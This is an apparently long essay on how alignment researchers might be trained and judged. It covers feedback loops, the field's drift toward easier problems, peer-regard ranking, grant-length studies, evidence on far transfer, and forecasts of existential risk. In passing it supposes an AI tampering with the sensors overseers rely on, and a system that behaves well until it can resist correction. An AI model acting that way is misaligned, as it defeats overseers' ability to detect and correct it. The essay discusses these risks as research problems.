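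Examples from the history of science make patience look better than it is, since people remember Darwin but forget most of those who stayed confused for years and discovered nothing. aysja accepts that some lines of research are dead ends and that it's hard to know which in advance, but worries that a filter strict enough to remove them all would also remove the great ideas, which often sound bad at first. Peter Higgs, who won a Nobel Prize for predicting a new particle, said that universities today wouldn't consider him productive enough to hire.

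### Faraday's quick experiments

Adam Scholl, another reader, told Arnold that a focus on feedback loops was closer to what had gone wrong in alignment research than to what had been missing. He agreed that better experimental evidence is good, other things being equal. But he thought that in practice, people who concentrate on quick feedback formalise their ideas too soon, or keep to lines of inquiry where they can easily justify each step. He had mostly seen them practise on trivial problems such as simple video games, and he didn't think this was a coincidence.

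Scholl also offered Michael Faraday as a counterexample to his own view. Faraday, whose 19th-century experiments helped explain electricity and magnetism, had excellent feedback and was also very good at finding the next question to ask. Scholl had expected the two to work against each other. He said he didn't know why Faraday's research seemed so much closer to what alignment needs than physics puzzles do.

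aysja uses Faraday too, as an example of open-ended play. Faraday did many of his experiments because they seemed interesting and not because they led to a goal he had chosen. He gave a whole series of lectures about candles, in which he kept pointing out something odd and asking what would happen if he changed it. His exploratory work prepared the way for James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism.

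The two descriptions are compatible. Faraday could see within minutes what a magnet did to a wire, and he was free to follow whatever surprised him. A trainee with a physics puzzle gets an answer almost as quickly, but she learns only whether she answered someone else's question correctly. If this explains the difference that puzzled Scholl, alignment researchers should look for quick experiments that can surprise them. Such experiments are easier to find for researchers who study current AI models than for those who study systems nobody has built.

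### The drift towards easier problems

A field may move away from its hardest questions even if every researcher in it is willing to live with confusion. John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, made this case in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He compares the field to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. He thinks most AI safety researchers work on easy problems rather than those most likely to decide whether humanity survives.

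His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers with similar backgrounds. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob spends the same months on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. He produces some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Anyone can see that he is producing something, though it is hard to measure whether his work makes extinction less likely.

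This process can change a field quickly. Suppose 50 newcomers start on a hard problem and 50 on an easier one. Each year, 10% of those on the hard problem and 70% of those on the easier one have results to show, and everyone else leaves. After one year, five people are left on the hard problem and 35 on the easier one. After two years, the expected numbers are 0.5 and 24.5, so only about one in 50 of those left is working on the hard problem, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters more.

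Selection may also work on whole theories. Wentworth suggests that if the head of an AI company hears one expert say that racing to build powerful AI is incompatible with safety, and hears another whose views seem to allow racing, they will probably adopt the second expert's views as company policy.

Wentworth adds a psychological explanation. A newcomer called Carol is working on the same problem as Alice when she notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it. In extreme cases nobody would see that anything was wrong, and researchers couldn't improve the system by trial and error. She briefly wonders whether the problem could be solved without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to begin, and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, perhaps by adding an assumption that makes the problem easier and saying that it would be impossible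 otherwise. Wentworth thinks that Arnold's exercise with *Baba Is You* reproduced this very reliably, and the three researchers who relied on one doubtful assumption after another do fit the description.

Wentworth proposes recruiting people who can already see how to approach the hard problems. He thinks this takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present one, so that they encourage each other's progress on the hard parts. He has also tried training people, and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study, a discouraging conclusion for a programme like Arnold's.

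### Replies to Wentworth

Readers disagreed about the post. One reviewer thought that much of what Wentworth condemns is a sensible preference for problems people can solve. The reviewer also said that Wentworth got some facts wrong, including the technical background of people in a well-known training programme, and disliked how Wentworth attributed a disagreement to the other side's mental failings. The reviewer added that Wentworth was holding alignment to an unusually high standard, since most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway.

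An organiser of a theory conference that Wentworth had praised shared some of his concerns but found blanket dismissals silly. He thought research on debate was vitally important and that alarming demonstrations of what AI models can do had probably influenced policy far more than deep theory. Another reader pointed out that researchers at the organisations he knew were clever and cared about the main problem, so they would want to know if their work obviously couldn't help even if it succeeded, and would probably have noticed.

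A more sympathetic reviewer found the account of the drift insightful but disagreed with Wentworth about the alternative. Wentworth wants people to tackle the central problem directly and work backwards from it. The reviewer thought that researchers with well-developed curiosity and research taste (the ability to judge in advance which questions will lead to useful results) could do great work without doing this. This is close to aysja's view, so the critics of quick feedback don't agree on what should replace it.

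The selection argument is plausible because it assumes only that easier problems give results sooner and that people without results tend to leave. But as Wentworth acknowledges, it predicts the same drift whether the easier work is useless or valuable, so the drift isn't evidence that the field is wasting its time. He takes that claim as given and leaves the argument for it to earlier posts. The explanation based on flinching is harder to test. He says that someone who flinches will always find a justification, so a researcher with good reasons for her choice has no obvious way to prove that she has them.

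### Judging research by mutual regard

Researchers who can't test their work against its purpose still have to decide whose work is good. Another member of the forum distinguishes two ways of doing this. One is direct evaluation, in which people see that research has achieved something they wanted, such as a treatment that cures patients. No one has yet aligned an AI system much more capable than people, so no one can evaluate alignment research this way. The other is to predict whether the work will help, which is what alignment researchers do when they call a piece of work good. The field's opinion combines these predictions.

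Some people's predictions count for more than others'. A researcher gains influence when respected colleagues praise her work, and her own praise then carries more weight. Google's original method for ranking web pages, PageRank, uses the same principle, because a link from an important page counts for more than a link from an obscure one. If each researcher divides her praise among the others, the rule is

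respect for a researcher = sum, over all the others, of (each one's respect × the share of their praise that she receives)

Suppose Dana splits her praise equally between Erik and Farah, Erik gives all of his to Dana, and Farah splits hers equally between Dana and Erik. They start with equal respect.

| Round | Dana | Erik | Farah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
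| 2 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Eventually | 44% | 33% | 22% |

The ranking settles within a few rounds, but it would be the same even if all three were wrong about what will help. An unknown inventor could prove that a heavy machine can fly by building one and flying it, but an unknown alignment theorist has to persuade people, who may be too busy to read her work and already have favourites. Early members of a field also have an advantage because there was less to read when they became known.

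The forum member who drew the distinction thinks this may be the best system available when direct evaluation is impossible, provided that people contribute their own judgements. The system gets worse as more people defer to whoever is popular. Others objected that researchers can agree for better reasons. If a group multiplies 67 by 23 in their heads, those who get it wrong can ask for an argument, and a sound one will convince them whether or not they respect the person making it. The forum member accepted this for arithmetic but doubted that it extends to alignment, where the arguments are longer and harder to check. One objector replied that researchers should still aim for this kind of agreement, and that relying on reputation is a failure.

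Funding is a problem for the critics of quick feedback. A researcher may spend years confused, and without early results her funder has to rely on her reputation or his own sense of her ability. Wentworth's separate community of physicists would have the same difficulty, since its members could judge their progress on the hard problems only by one another's approval.

### Arnold's reply to the critics

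Arnold replied to aysja and Scholl in the same discussion that his post was mainly about training people, not about how they should do research. He agreed that researchers shouldn't choose a project because it gives good feedback, and that people who limit themselves to such projects will end up Goodharting. He wanted a better way to train people for vague, early-stage science. He also reminded the critics that he considered the physics puzzles inadequate and meant to replace them.

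Arnold thought the harm they feared was already happening, since researchers were drifting towards work that gave them quick results. He agreed with Wentworth about the problem but thought the solution was better training. Without it, the only option he saw was for researchers to follow their curiosity for months or years and hope that their research taste was good. He would still have many people try this if there were nothing better, but he compared it to a lottery and thought relying on it would be sad.

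The distinction between training and choosing research answers part of the criticism. Arnold could accept that a researcher may need to work without a target, as Darwin's example shows, and still want her to practise on puzzles in the evenings. But he also wants people to look for better feedback in their main jobs, where the objection still applies. He admits that it is hard to turn a vague question into a measurable one without losing what mattered about it, though he doubts it is harder than solving alignment. aysja argues that people often can't tell what mattered until they understand the subject.

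Arnold also said he would be extremely surprised if aysja and Scholl spent a day designing feedback loops suited to early science and found nothing they thought worth trying. The challenge was fair, but an idea that seems worth trying may still fail, and after a year his own exercises had not clearly helped anyone.

He later limited this advice. He now wants his plans to work backwards from the key problems and also forwards through achievable steps with reasonably good feedback. If there is no such feedback, he tries to invent it, but he warns against taking this too far. He mentions a note in which Wentworth said he had predictably wasted time by focusing too much on feedback loops.

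### Avoiding the single attempt

Players in the *Baba Is You* exercise found it very hard to plan a whole level without moving, and some people concluded that alignment researchers should practise until they could do it. In *Alignment is not all you need*, the former mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob instead draws the lesson that people should avoid situations where they have to solve a complex problem at the first attempt. He recalls a fairy tale in which a woman despairs because an axe hanging in her cottage might one day fall on a son she doesn't yet have, and nobody in the family thinks of taking it down.

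He thinks it is basically impossible to solve such a problem in one go, at least without help from something more intelligent than people. He would therefore give up on scenarios in which researchers learn nothing new before the decisive moment, and work on making scenarios in which they do learn more likely. Understanding of AI has grown a great deal in a few years, and he expects this to continue. In the meantime, he would have researchers sketch several ways AI might develop, think about how it will fit in with government and industry, and try to understand the systems themselves better.

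Vaintrob thinks a complete plan can also leave people searching under the streetlight, where it is easiest to look, because its author can use only the ideas available today. Wentworth makes the same criticism of people who work on whatever is easy. Both dangers are real, and a funder who tries to avoid one may run into the other.

Vaintrob also compares planning to chess. Beginners at his school put great weight on the rule against touching a piece before deciding on a move. Strong players in friendly games constantly moved the pieces around to show each other what might happen. They could have done this in their heads, but he thinks better ideas and intuitions set them apart. If he is right, people who practise holding a long plan in their heads are training a skill that beginners overrate.

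In reply, Arnold largely agreed that real plans won't run from beginning to end, but he still wanted researchers to explain clearly how their work could help with the hard parts of the problem. He thought trying to do this should worry theorists, who have little feedback, and also people who experiment on current models, because nobody knows how far their results apply to much more capable systems.

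Avoiding situations that allow only one attempt is good advice, but individual researchers usually can't follow it, because companies and governments decide when to build and release a system, and therefore how many attempts there will be. Small failures also provide practice only if they resemble the large one. If a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to resist correction, people may face that failure for the first time even after many attempts at other problems.

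### Longer grants and scientific discovery

The claim that short review cycles harm discovery is easier to test in ordinary science. Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested it in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011) by comparing two ways of funding biomedical research in the United States. In the years the study covers, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private foundation, appointed scientists for five years at a time and let them change direction. Its first review was lenient, and scientists it didn't renew got about two years of reduced funding. A standard grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, usually lasted three to five years, paid for a particular project and stopped if the scientist failed to renew it.

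The study compared 73 scientists whom the institute had appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on standard grants. Azoulay and his co-authors gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the appointed scientists, and looked at how each group's work changed over time.

They estimated that an appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number that ranked among the most cited 1% by 96%. The appointed scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. They interpret this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks, because if the committee had merely picked rising stars, there would be little reason to expect more failures. But the scientists' total output also rose. If the estimates are comparable,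 failures made up about the same share of their work as before (1.35 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 0.97), while the most-cited papers made up a share about 40% larger (1.96 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.41).

The institute didn't choose scientists at random, and its reviewers may have seen promise that earlier publications didn't show. Its appointments also bring more money and prestige, either of which could raise citations, so we can't tell from the study how much of the difference came from the longer horizon. The scientists were also outstanding, and they worked in a field with known questions, established methods, and experiments that give clear answers.

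The institute's scientists also got feedback. Eminent researchers reviewed their work in some depth, and they got results from their own experiments as quickly as anyone else. The main difference was that they had more time before a bad result could end their funding. A laboratory experiment by Florian Ederer and Manso, *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (2013), separates feedback from its consequences more cleanly. People ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds and saw their profits after each one. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of the profits from every round, and some a share of the profits from the last ten rounds only. The last group explored more and was the most likely to find the best strategy. In a further comparison, the threat of losing the job after poor early results discouraged exploration.

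The players all received the same kind of feedback at the same speed, so the difference must come from the pay rule. This supports part of aysja's case, because people play safe when someone rewards or punishes them for early results. It also suggests that a funder can let researchers see quick results without making their next grant depend on those results. But a lemonade stand has a known goal, and the best strategy already existed for players to find.

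Later work makes longer grants alone look less promising. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham asked American academics how hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths would affect their research. Longer grants made only those with tenure more willing to take risks. Longer and larger grants both made researchers less concerned with speed. These effects were small, and most researchers would give up very little money for more time. The answers are predictions, and researchers may act differently with a real grant. But a researcher without a permanent job has to show results to her next employer even if her funder is patient, so a longer grant may not give her the freedom that Darwin had.

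## Does practice on exercises carry over to real problems?

Arnold told his critics that the puzzles were for training researchers, not for deciding what they should research. This answer works only if the skills people gain from quick feedback on puzzles also make them better at research.

Even a little transfer could be worth having, but a trainee would struggle to notice it. Suppose a programme officer gets 60% of her practice puzzles and 60% of her grant decisions right, and practice raises her puzzle score to 80%. At two grant decisions a year, she will make one more good decision every two and a half years if the whole gain carries over, and one more every 25 years if a tenth of it does. She couldn't tell from her own record which had happened, so the evidence has to come from experiments with quicker results.

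Psychologists distinguish near transfer, between closely related tasks, from far transfer, between tasks that have little in common. Someone who can use a Samsung phone will soon manage an iPhone, which is near transfer. If Latin lessons made people better at mathematics, that would be far transfer. Near transfer is common, but the evidence for far transfer is much weaker, and practice on physics puzzles would have to transfer far to improve decisions about grants.

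### Chess, music and memory training

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability. This may only mean that clever people are more likely to take up chess and stick with it. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) examines whether the training itself helps by pooling experiments that gave children lessons in chess or music, or exercises for working memory (the ability to hold and use information for a short time). The experimenters then tested the children on other things, such as mathematics, reading and general intelligence.

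Children trained in chess, music or memory did better than other children, but the effects were smaller in the better experiments. Chess had an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. The averages for music and memory training were 0.16 and 0.12. The better experiments compared the trained children with an active control group, who did some other new activity and so had the same excitement and the same reasons to expect an improvement. The other studies used a passive control group, who carried on as usual.

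| Training and test | Advantage over a passive control group (standard deviations) | Advantage over an active control group (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Music, tested on other skills | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory, tested on other skills | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Working memory, tested on other memory tasks | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Only one chess study had an active control group, and it found an advantage of 0.10. Children who did the memory exercises improved at other memory tasks whichever group they were compared with, but the improvement didn't extend much beyond memory tasks.

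A likely reason that skills rarely carry over to unrelated fields is that expertise consists largely of specific knowledge. A chess master recognises tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, which are no use outside chess. Sala and Gobet favour an old theory that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share. They advise schools to teach particular subjects instead of general problem-solving, and suggest that funders consider giving up on research into transfer between unrelated fields.

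Later reviews mostly agree. Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, again describe transfer as limited to the trained field and, at best, similar ones. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* (2024) concludes the same about general perceptual or cognitive exercises meant to improve athletes' performance. There are exceptions. For example, *Psychological perspectives on expertise* mentions a report that computerised cognitive training improved performance on a bookkeeping task.

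These results are evidence against the idea that hard puzzles strengthen the mind in general. They are weaker evidence against Arnold's method, in which trainees stop after every puzzle to work out what it taught them about thinking and where else they could use it. Chess lessons aren't usually designed to do this. In *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning* (2023), a written conversation, a colleague showed Arnold sceptical remarks by Tetlock and the economist Bryan Caplan about transfer. Arnold found them intimidating, but replied that he had never expected Latin to help with mathematics. He hoped for transfer between kinds of work that share some skills.

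### Why an average can mislead

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, think it is a mistake to look for a single figure for far transfer, because the task in which people learn a skill can differ from the task in which they need it along nine dimensions. These include the subject, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, and whether people have to realise for themselves that the skill applies. For example, one study might test children on a new subject in the same classroom the next day, while another might test adults on the same subject at work a year later. Both could count as far transfer, but the average of their results would not accurately describe either one.

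Barnett and Ceci conclude that substantial evidence supports transfer under some conditions, but that many important combinations of conditions remain untested. The programme officer's practice differs from her real work on nearly every dimension. She practises physics in a workshop, and months later she reads a proposal about vaccines in her office, where nobody tells her when to list her assumptions.

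A supporter of puzzles could misuse this argument by blaming every failure to transfer on the wrong conditions. Supporters can avoid this by saying in advance which conditions should produce transfer, and then testing those. Sala and Gobet's averages are still good evidence about the kinds of training they cover.

### Deliberate mistakes and long courses

Arnold commissioned *Transfer Learning in Humans*, a review of the research by a writer who goes by niplav (2024). It is a quick survey: niplav spent about 20 hours on it, looked at 50 papers and read ten of them. Its figures are niplav's reading of other people's studies. In the review, niplav agrees that far transfer is difficult but finds some forms of training more promising than chess.

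niplav ranked error management training first. Trainers encourage people to explore, make mistakes and think about what went wrong, and give them little other guidance. A 2008 analysis pooled studies in which 2,183 people learned to use software or to program. Those who had this training did 0.44 standard deviations better overall than people whose training steered them away from mistakes. When the test required them to adapt what they had learned to a new situation, the advantage was 0.8. There was an advantage only if people could clearly tell when they had made a mistake.

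Arnold's exercises are much like this method, since his trainees get many puzzles wrong, find out for certain, and go over their mistakes. But the people in these studies were still using software at the end, so they hadn't carried the skill over to a very different task. Long-range research also doesn't meet the condition that mistakes be clear, so trainees might use the method to learn a skill from puzzles but couldn't easily keep using the method in their jobs.

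Long courses came second. In a 1986 Venezuelan experiment, 895 school students took either a control course or a year-long decision-making course with lessons four days a week. The decision-making students did better on three general tests, by 0.35, 0.43 and 0.11 standard deviations. This is a useful amount of far transfer, but *Transfer Learning in Humans* notes that the researchers assigned whole classes to the courses rather than individual students. The results could therefore reflect unusually good teachers in a few classes. A more recent study of 182 students found that a one-semester course on geographical information systems had a very small benefit on tests of spatial and verbal problems.

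Another 1986 experiment taught 347 people the law of large numbers, the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones. Some just read a description, while others also worked through examples of where the rule did and didn't apply. The examples made people better at using the rule on new problems. By niplav's reading, someone who would otherwise have solved half of them would have solved about 73%. This is closer to what a programme officer needs, because the rule also applies to grants. If she applied it, she would be wary of reading much into ten years of her own results. A principle like this can be useful in many fields without making anyone more intelligent, provided people notice when it applies.

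The review also describes a method in which trainers interview experts about difficult cases and turn the cases into simulations for beginners. This has sometimes made training more than ten times as fast, but it isn't available in AI alignment because nobody can yet say who the experts are.

### Practising the job itself

People need far transfer if they can't practise long-range research directly. Practice on something else will probably achieve less than direct practice, so the effect of direct practice is a useful comparison. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined 88 studies with 11,135 participants. They defined deliberate practice as structured activities created to improve performance. The average correlation between hours of practice and performance was 0.35, so differences in practice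 were associated with about 12% of the variance in performance (0.35² ≈ 0.12).

They later corrected their figures, which Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, give as follows.

| Field | Share of the difference in performance that goes with practice |
|---|---|
| Games | 24% |
| Music | 23% |
| Sports | 20% |
| Education | 5% |
| Professions | 1% |
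| All fields | 14% |

The original analysis also sorted activities by how predictable they were. Practice accounted for 24% of the differences in performance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12% in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Research on existential risk is a profession and rarely predictable, so it belongs to the groups where practice accounted for the least, both by field and by predictability. But the figure for professions is rough because it comes from only seven results and 321 people.

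Practice can help people improve even if it accounts for only a small share of the differences in performance between them. If everyone improved by the same amount, hours of practice might account for none of the remaining differences. Hambrick and colleagues accept that training can produce huge improvements. They cite a student who could repeat about seven random digits at first and 79 after more than 200 hours of practice. A trainee wants to know how much she will improve, but their figures measure how well practice predicts who is best.

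K. Anders Ericsson, who introduced the term deliberate practice with two colleagues in 1993, disputed the analysis. In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Harwell (2019) say the term originally had a much narrower meaning. A qualified teacher assesses the student and sets a goal the student can picture. The student then practises alone, with immediate feedback, and gets closer to the goal over repeated attempts. By this standard, Macnamara and colleagues had counted many activities that weren't deliberate practice. One study in their analysis measured the hours nursing students spent in lectures and seminars. Another included the time athletes spent watching their sport on television, which the less successful athletes did more.

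Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies that met their criteria, which also allowed solitary practice without a regular teacher. In these studies, practice accounted for 29% of the differences in performance, or 61% after a correction for measurement error. People can't remember exactly how much they practised over 15 years, and such errors make the link with performance look weaker than it is. Ericsson and Harwell estimated the reliability of these memories at 0.6, where 1 is perfect. Dividing 29% by 0.6 gives 48%, and the rest of the increase comes from allowing for errors in the measures of performance. So about half of the 61% depends on assumptions about the size of the measurement errors.

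Hambrick and colleagues reply that Ericsson kept changing the definition. In some papers a teacher had to design the practice, while in others the performers could do it themselves. When he reviewed their analysis, he rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including several he had earlier used as evidence for deliberate practice and some he had co-written. They have a good point, since a theory is hard to test if the definition of its main term changes, but Ericsson and Harwell are also right that watching television isn't practice.

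Neither side offers much support for Arnold's case. If Macnamara and colleagues are right, practice matters least in the kind of work he cares about. If Ericsson is right, practice works best with a teacher who already knows which exercises are effective, and no such teacher exists for research on existential risk. Both sides also discuss people who practise music to get better at music, which doesn't show whether exercises improve performance on different problems.

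### An hour of training for forecasters

The most encouraging experiment comes from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, took part in tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events around the world, and the organisers scored the estimates once the answers were known. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, 2016) describes the results of a short training module.

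The project randomly assigned some forecasters to the module and others to no training. The module took less than an hour, and its advice included starting from how often similar events had happened before, updating forecasts as news came in, and watching for common biases. In each of the four years, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's.

For a well-calibrated forecaster with a score of 0.20, a 10% improvement would mean being right about 76% of the time instead of 72%. This gain is modest, but impressive for an hour's work. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the trained group was simply more talented.

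The test was close to the training, since the module taught people to forecast world events and the test had them do the same. They still had to apply general advice to new questions on many different subjects for months afterwards. In Barnett and Ceci's terms, the time and the subject changed somewhat, but the purpose stayed the same. Because the test was a forecasting tournament, people didn't have to recognize for themselves that the advice applied.

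The control group was also passive, and people who have just had some training may try harder. The measured benefits of music lessons nearly disappeared in studies with active control groups, so it would be useful to know how forecasters do after an hour of training in something irrelevant. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a short course can improve judgement on new questions of the same general kind. It doesn't show that forecasters become better at anything else, and niplav searched for research on whether forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another and found none.

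### What practitioners noticed

In *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Arnold recalls playing a calibration game, a quiz in which players state how sure they are of each answer. He became good at it within a couple of hours. The skill didn't carry over very well when he started making predictions about things he cared about, even though he was putting a number on his confidence in both cases. Decades of informally guessing what would happen in his own life hadn't made him well calibrated either.

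Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner make a similar claim in *Superforecasting*, which niplav quotes. They say that bridge players may learn to judge very accurately how many tricks they will win, but that calibration learned in one setting transfers poorly, if at all, to another. niplav asked around for the research behind this claim, and people pointed only to the finding about bridge.

Quizzes may not prepare people for real predictions, because being unsure of a fact feels different from being unsure about one's own plans. Someone predicting whether her project will finish on time wants it to, and has to imagine obstacles that no quiz would mention, while a player guessing the length of the Nile has no stake in the answer. If quizzes don't prepare her, she would have to practise on predictions about her own plans, which take much longer to resolve.

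Arnold still thinks transfer is possible, but only if a trainee can do four things. In *Feedback-loops, Deliberate Practice, and Transfer Learning*, he lists them roughly as follows:

1. Notice her own thoughts, and learn by testing what happens when she changes them.
2. Work out which smaller skills make up a large one.
3. Find a way to train each of the smaller skills.
4. Recognise which of them a new field calls for, and use them there.

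She needs all four, so a weakness in any one can spoil the result. If she had a 70% chance of managing each one, independently of the others, she would manage all four only 24% of the time. This might help explain why ordinary lessons transfer so badly, since a chess course may train many small skills but never the last step.

Arnold's main example is dealing with overwhelm, the feeling of having more to keep track of than the mind can hold. A programmer might need to understand five unfamiliar parts of a system, each with five problems. Arnold used to give up at this point and ask a colleague. Now he writes everything down and works through it. He says he identified the skill while reading machine learning papers, then used it on physics puzzles and in teaching.

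Arnold expects people who practise in only one setting to learn a narrow version of the skill. For example, someone who always takes notes on a laptop will be stuck at a tense dinner party, where she has to follow several people's feelings and can't be seen writing. As a workaround, she could move her cutlery around to stand for the guests, or make notes in the bathroom. Arnold thinks someone who has practised in several settings, and paid attention to what they have in common, will cope better in a new one.

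The colleague in the conversation had a similar experience while learning to fly. He found he could sweep his eyes over all the instruments without stopping to check each one, and anything unusual would come to mind a moment later. He felt this habit then made him a faster reader.

These reports make transfer easier to imagine, but they are weak evidence that it happens. Both men described skills they believed had carried over, and people seldom notice the ones that didn't. Arnold did become a better programmer, but over the same period he worked alongside more skilled colleagues, hired a tutor and started using ChatGPT, and he gives these much of the credit.

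### A trial in random order

Arnold's original post, *Feedbackloop-first Rationality*, sketches an experiment that could settle part of the question. A large group of people would practise in several fields as different from each other as possible, ideally over a few months. Each problem would take between a couple of hours and a couple of days. While working, people would record how likely they thought their current approach was to succeed. Afterwards they would try to draw general lessons about how to think. The organisers would randomise the order of the fields for each person.

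With three fields, the plan might look like this.

| Group | First month | Second month | Third month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Physics puzzles | Finding bugs in programs | Biology problems |
| B | Finding bugs in programs | Biology problems | Physics puzzles |
| C | Biology problems | Physics puzzles | Finding bugs in programs |

Group A starts the physics puzzles with no training, while group B starts them after two months of work on bugs and biology. If group B does better, something it learned from that work may have helped with physics. The random order matters because a person who does well in all three fields might simply be clever. In an earlier version of the idea, from 2021, Arnold wasn't sure whether he wanted to train people's thinking or just check it. Three varied tests could be a sensible way to choose researchers even if nobody learned anything from them.

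The trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between early and late groups, by the usual standards, each group needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

people. For an effect of 0.3, similar to that of the Venezuelan course, this is about 175 people in each group. For an effect of 0.1, it is nearly 1,600. Pooling the results from all three fields would reduce these numbers, but the trial would still take up months of many people's time, and Arnold himself called the plan expensive. He presented it as a first draft that he might not follow.

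A better score in the third month could have causes other than the training. By then, people know the routine and the staff. Some may have heard about the puzzles from those who did them earlier. Those who found the work hardest may have dropped out, leaving a stronger group. Arnold's plan therefore includes a control group that doesn't do the whole programme. If its members tried the physics puzzles for the first time in the third month and did as well as group B, the training probably wasn't responsible for group B's score.

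Two such groups would be better, as Sala and Gobet recommend for any study of far transfer. One would carry on as usual. The other would spend the same number of hours on something equally absorbing, perhaps the same exercises without the predictions and the reflection. If group B beat the first but not the second, the time spent on hard problems might have helped, but Arnold's method would have added nothing. The organisers should also count, as far as they can, the results of everyone they assigned to a group, including people who left.

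The trial would strongly support Arnold if late groups clearly outperformed both control groups in every field. The support would be stronger still if people also got better at predicting which of their approaches would fail in a new field, since this is close to what he means by research taste. The trial would count against him if it was large enough to detect a useful effect, but people improved steadily within each field and then started the next one no better than beginners. That would fit everything Sala and Gobet found. A small trial that found no clear difference would be very weak evidence either way.

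Even a clear success in the trial would not show that the training helps with real research on existential risk. Like the puzzles, every problem in the trial would have a clear question and a known answer, which that research often lacks. The subject would change from month to month, but the teachers, time limits and reminder to reflect would stay the same. To test the training on real research, the organisers could follow participants into their jobs and ask independent experts to compare their work with the control group's, without telling the experts who had been trained. But the experts would be giving opinions on work whose results nobody can see. Arnold expects researchers to develop decent taste within a field through trial and error, but doubts that it carries over well to fields they haven't mastered. He thinks people are guessing when they say what good taste looks like in research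 on existential safety.

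## Does near-term accuracy show whose long-term judgement to trust?

A funder could look for people who already judge well instead of training people to do so. Superforecasters seem promising, but Tetlock and his colleagues identified the first ones in the Good Judgment Project, where most questions ran for only one to six months (Muehlhauser, 2019, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*). A funder who trusts their forecasts about extinction by 2100 assumes that the same skill works over a period more than a hundred times as long.

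The Forecasting Research Institute has collected the most evidence on this question. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest forecasting tournament on existential risk. Its participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, answered 172 questions on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. The experts typically came from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. Some questions could be resolved within two years, but others can't be until 2100.

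### The gap between experts and superforecasters

The tournament had four stages. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Superforecasters and experts also shared their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded good written explanations and accuracy on questions due by 2030. For questions with later dates, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers.

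These median estimates for 2100 come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
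| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Suppose a grant would cut the risk of human extinction from AI by a tenth. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, it would save 24 million lives in expectation on the experts' estimate and three million on the superforecasters'. The grant's estimated value therefore differs eightfold depending on whom we believe. But this may not change which risk gets the next dollar, because both groups gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks.

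Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart in percentage points on AI. In relative terms, they were about as far apart on extinction by nuclear war, which experts put at 0.55% and superforecasters at 0.074%. People who gave a high estimate for one risk also tended to give high estimates for the others. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director suggests that people may differ in how fragile they think the world is in general.

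The experts who took part may also have been unusually worried about existential risk. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long paid attention to that risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One reader of the institute's report pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Four months of argument changed few minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by the outcome soon. But someone who sincerely expected AI to do little harm this decade and a great deal later would show the same pattern of forecasts.

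### Thirty-eight answers

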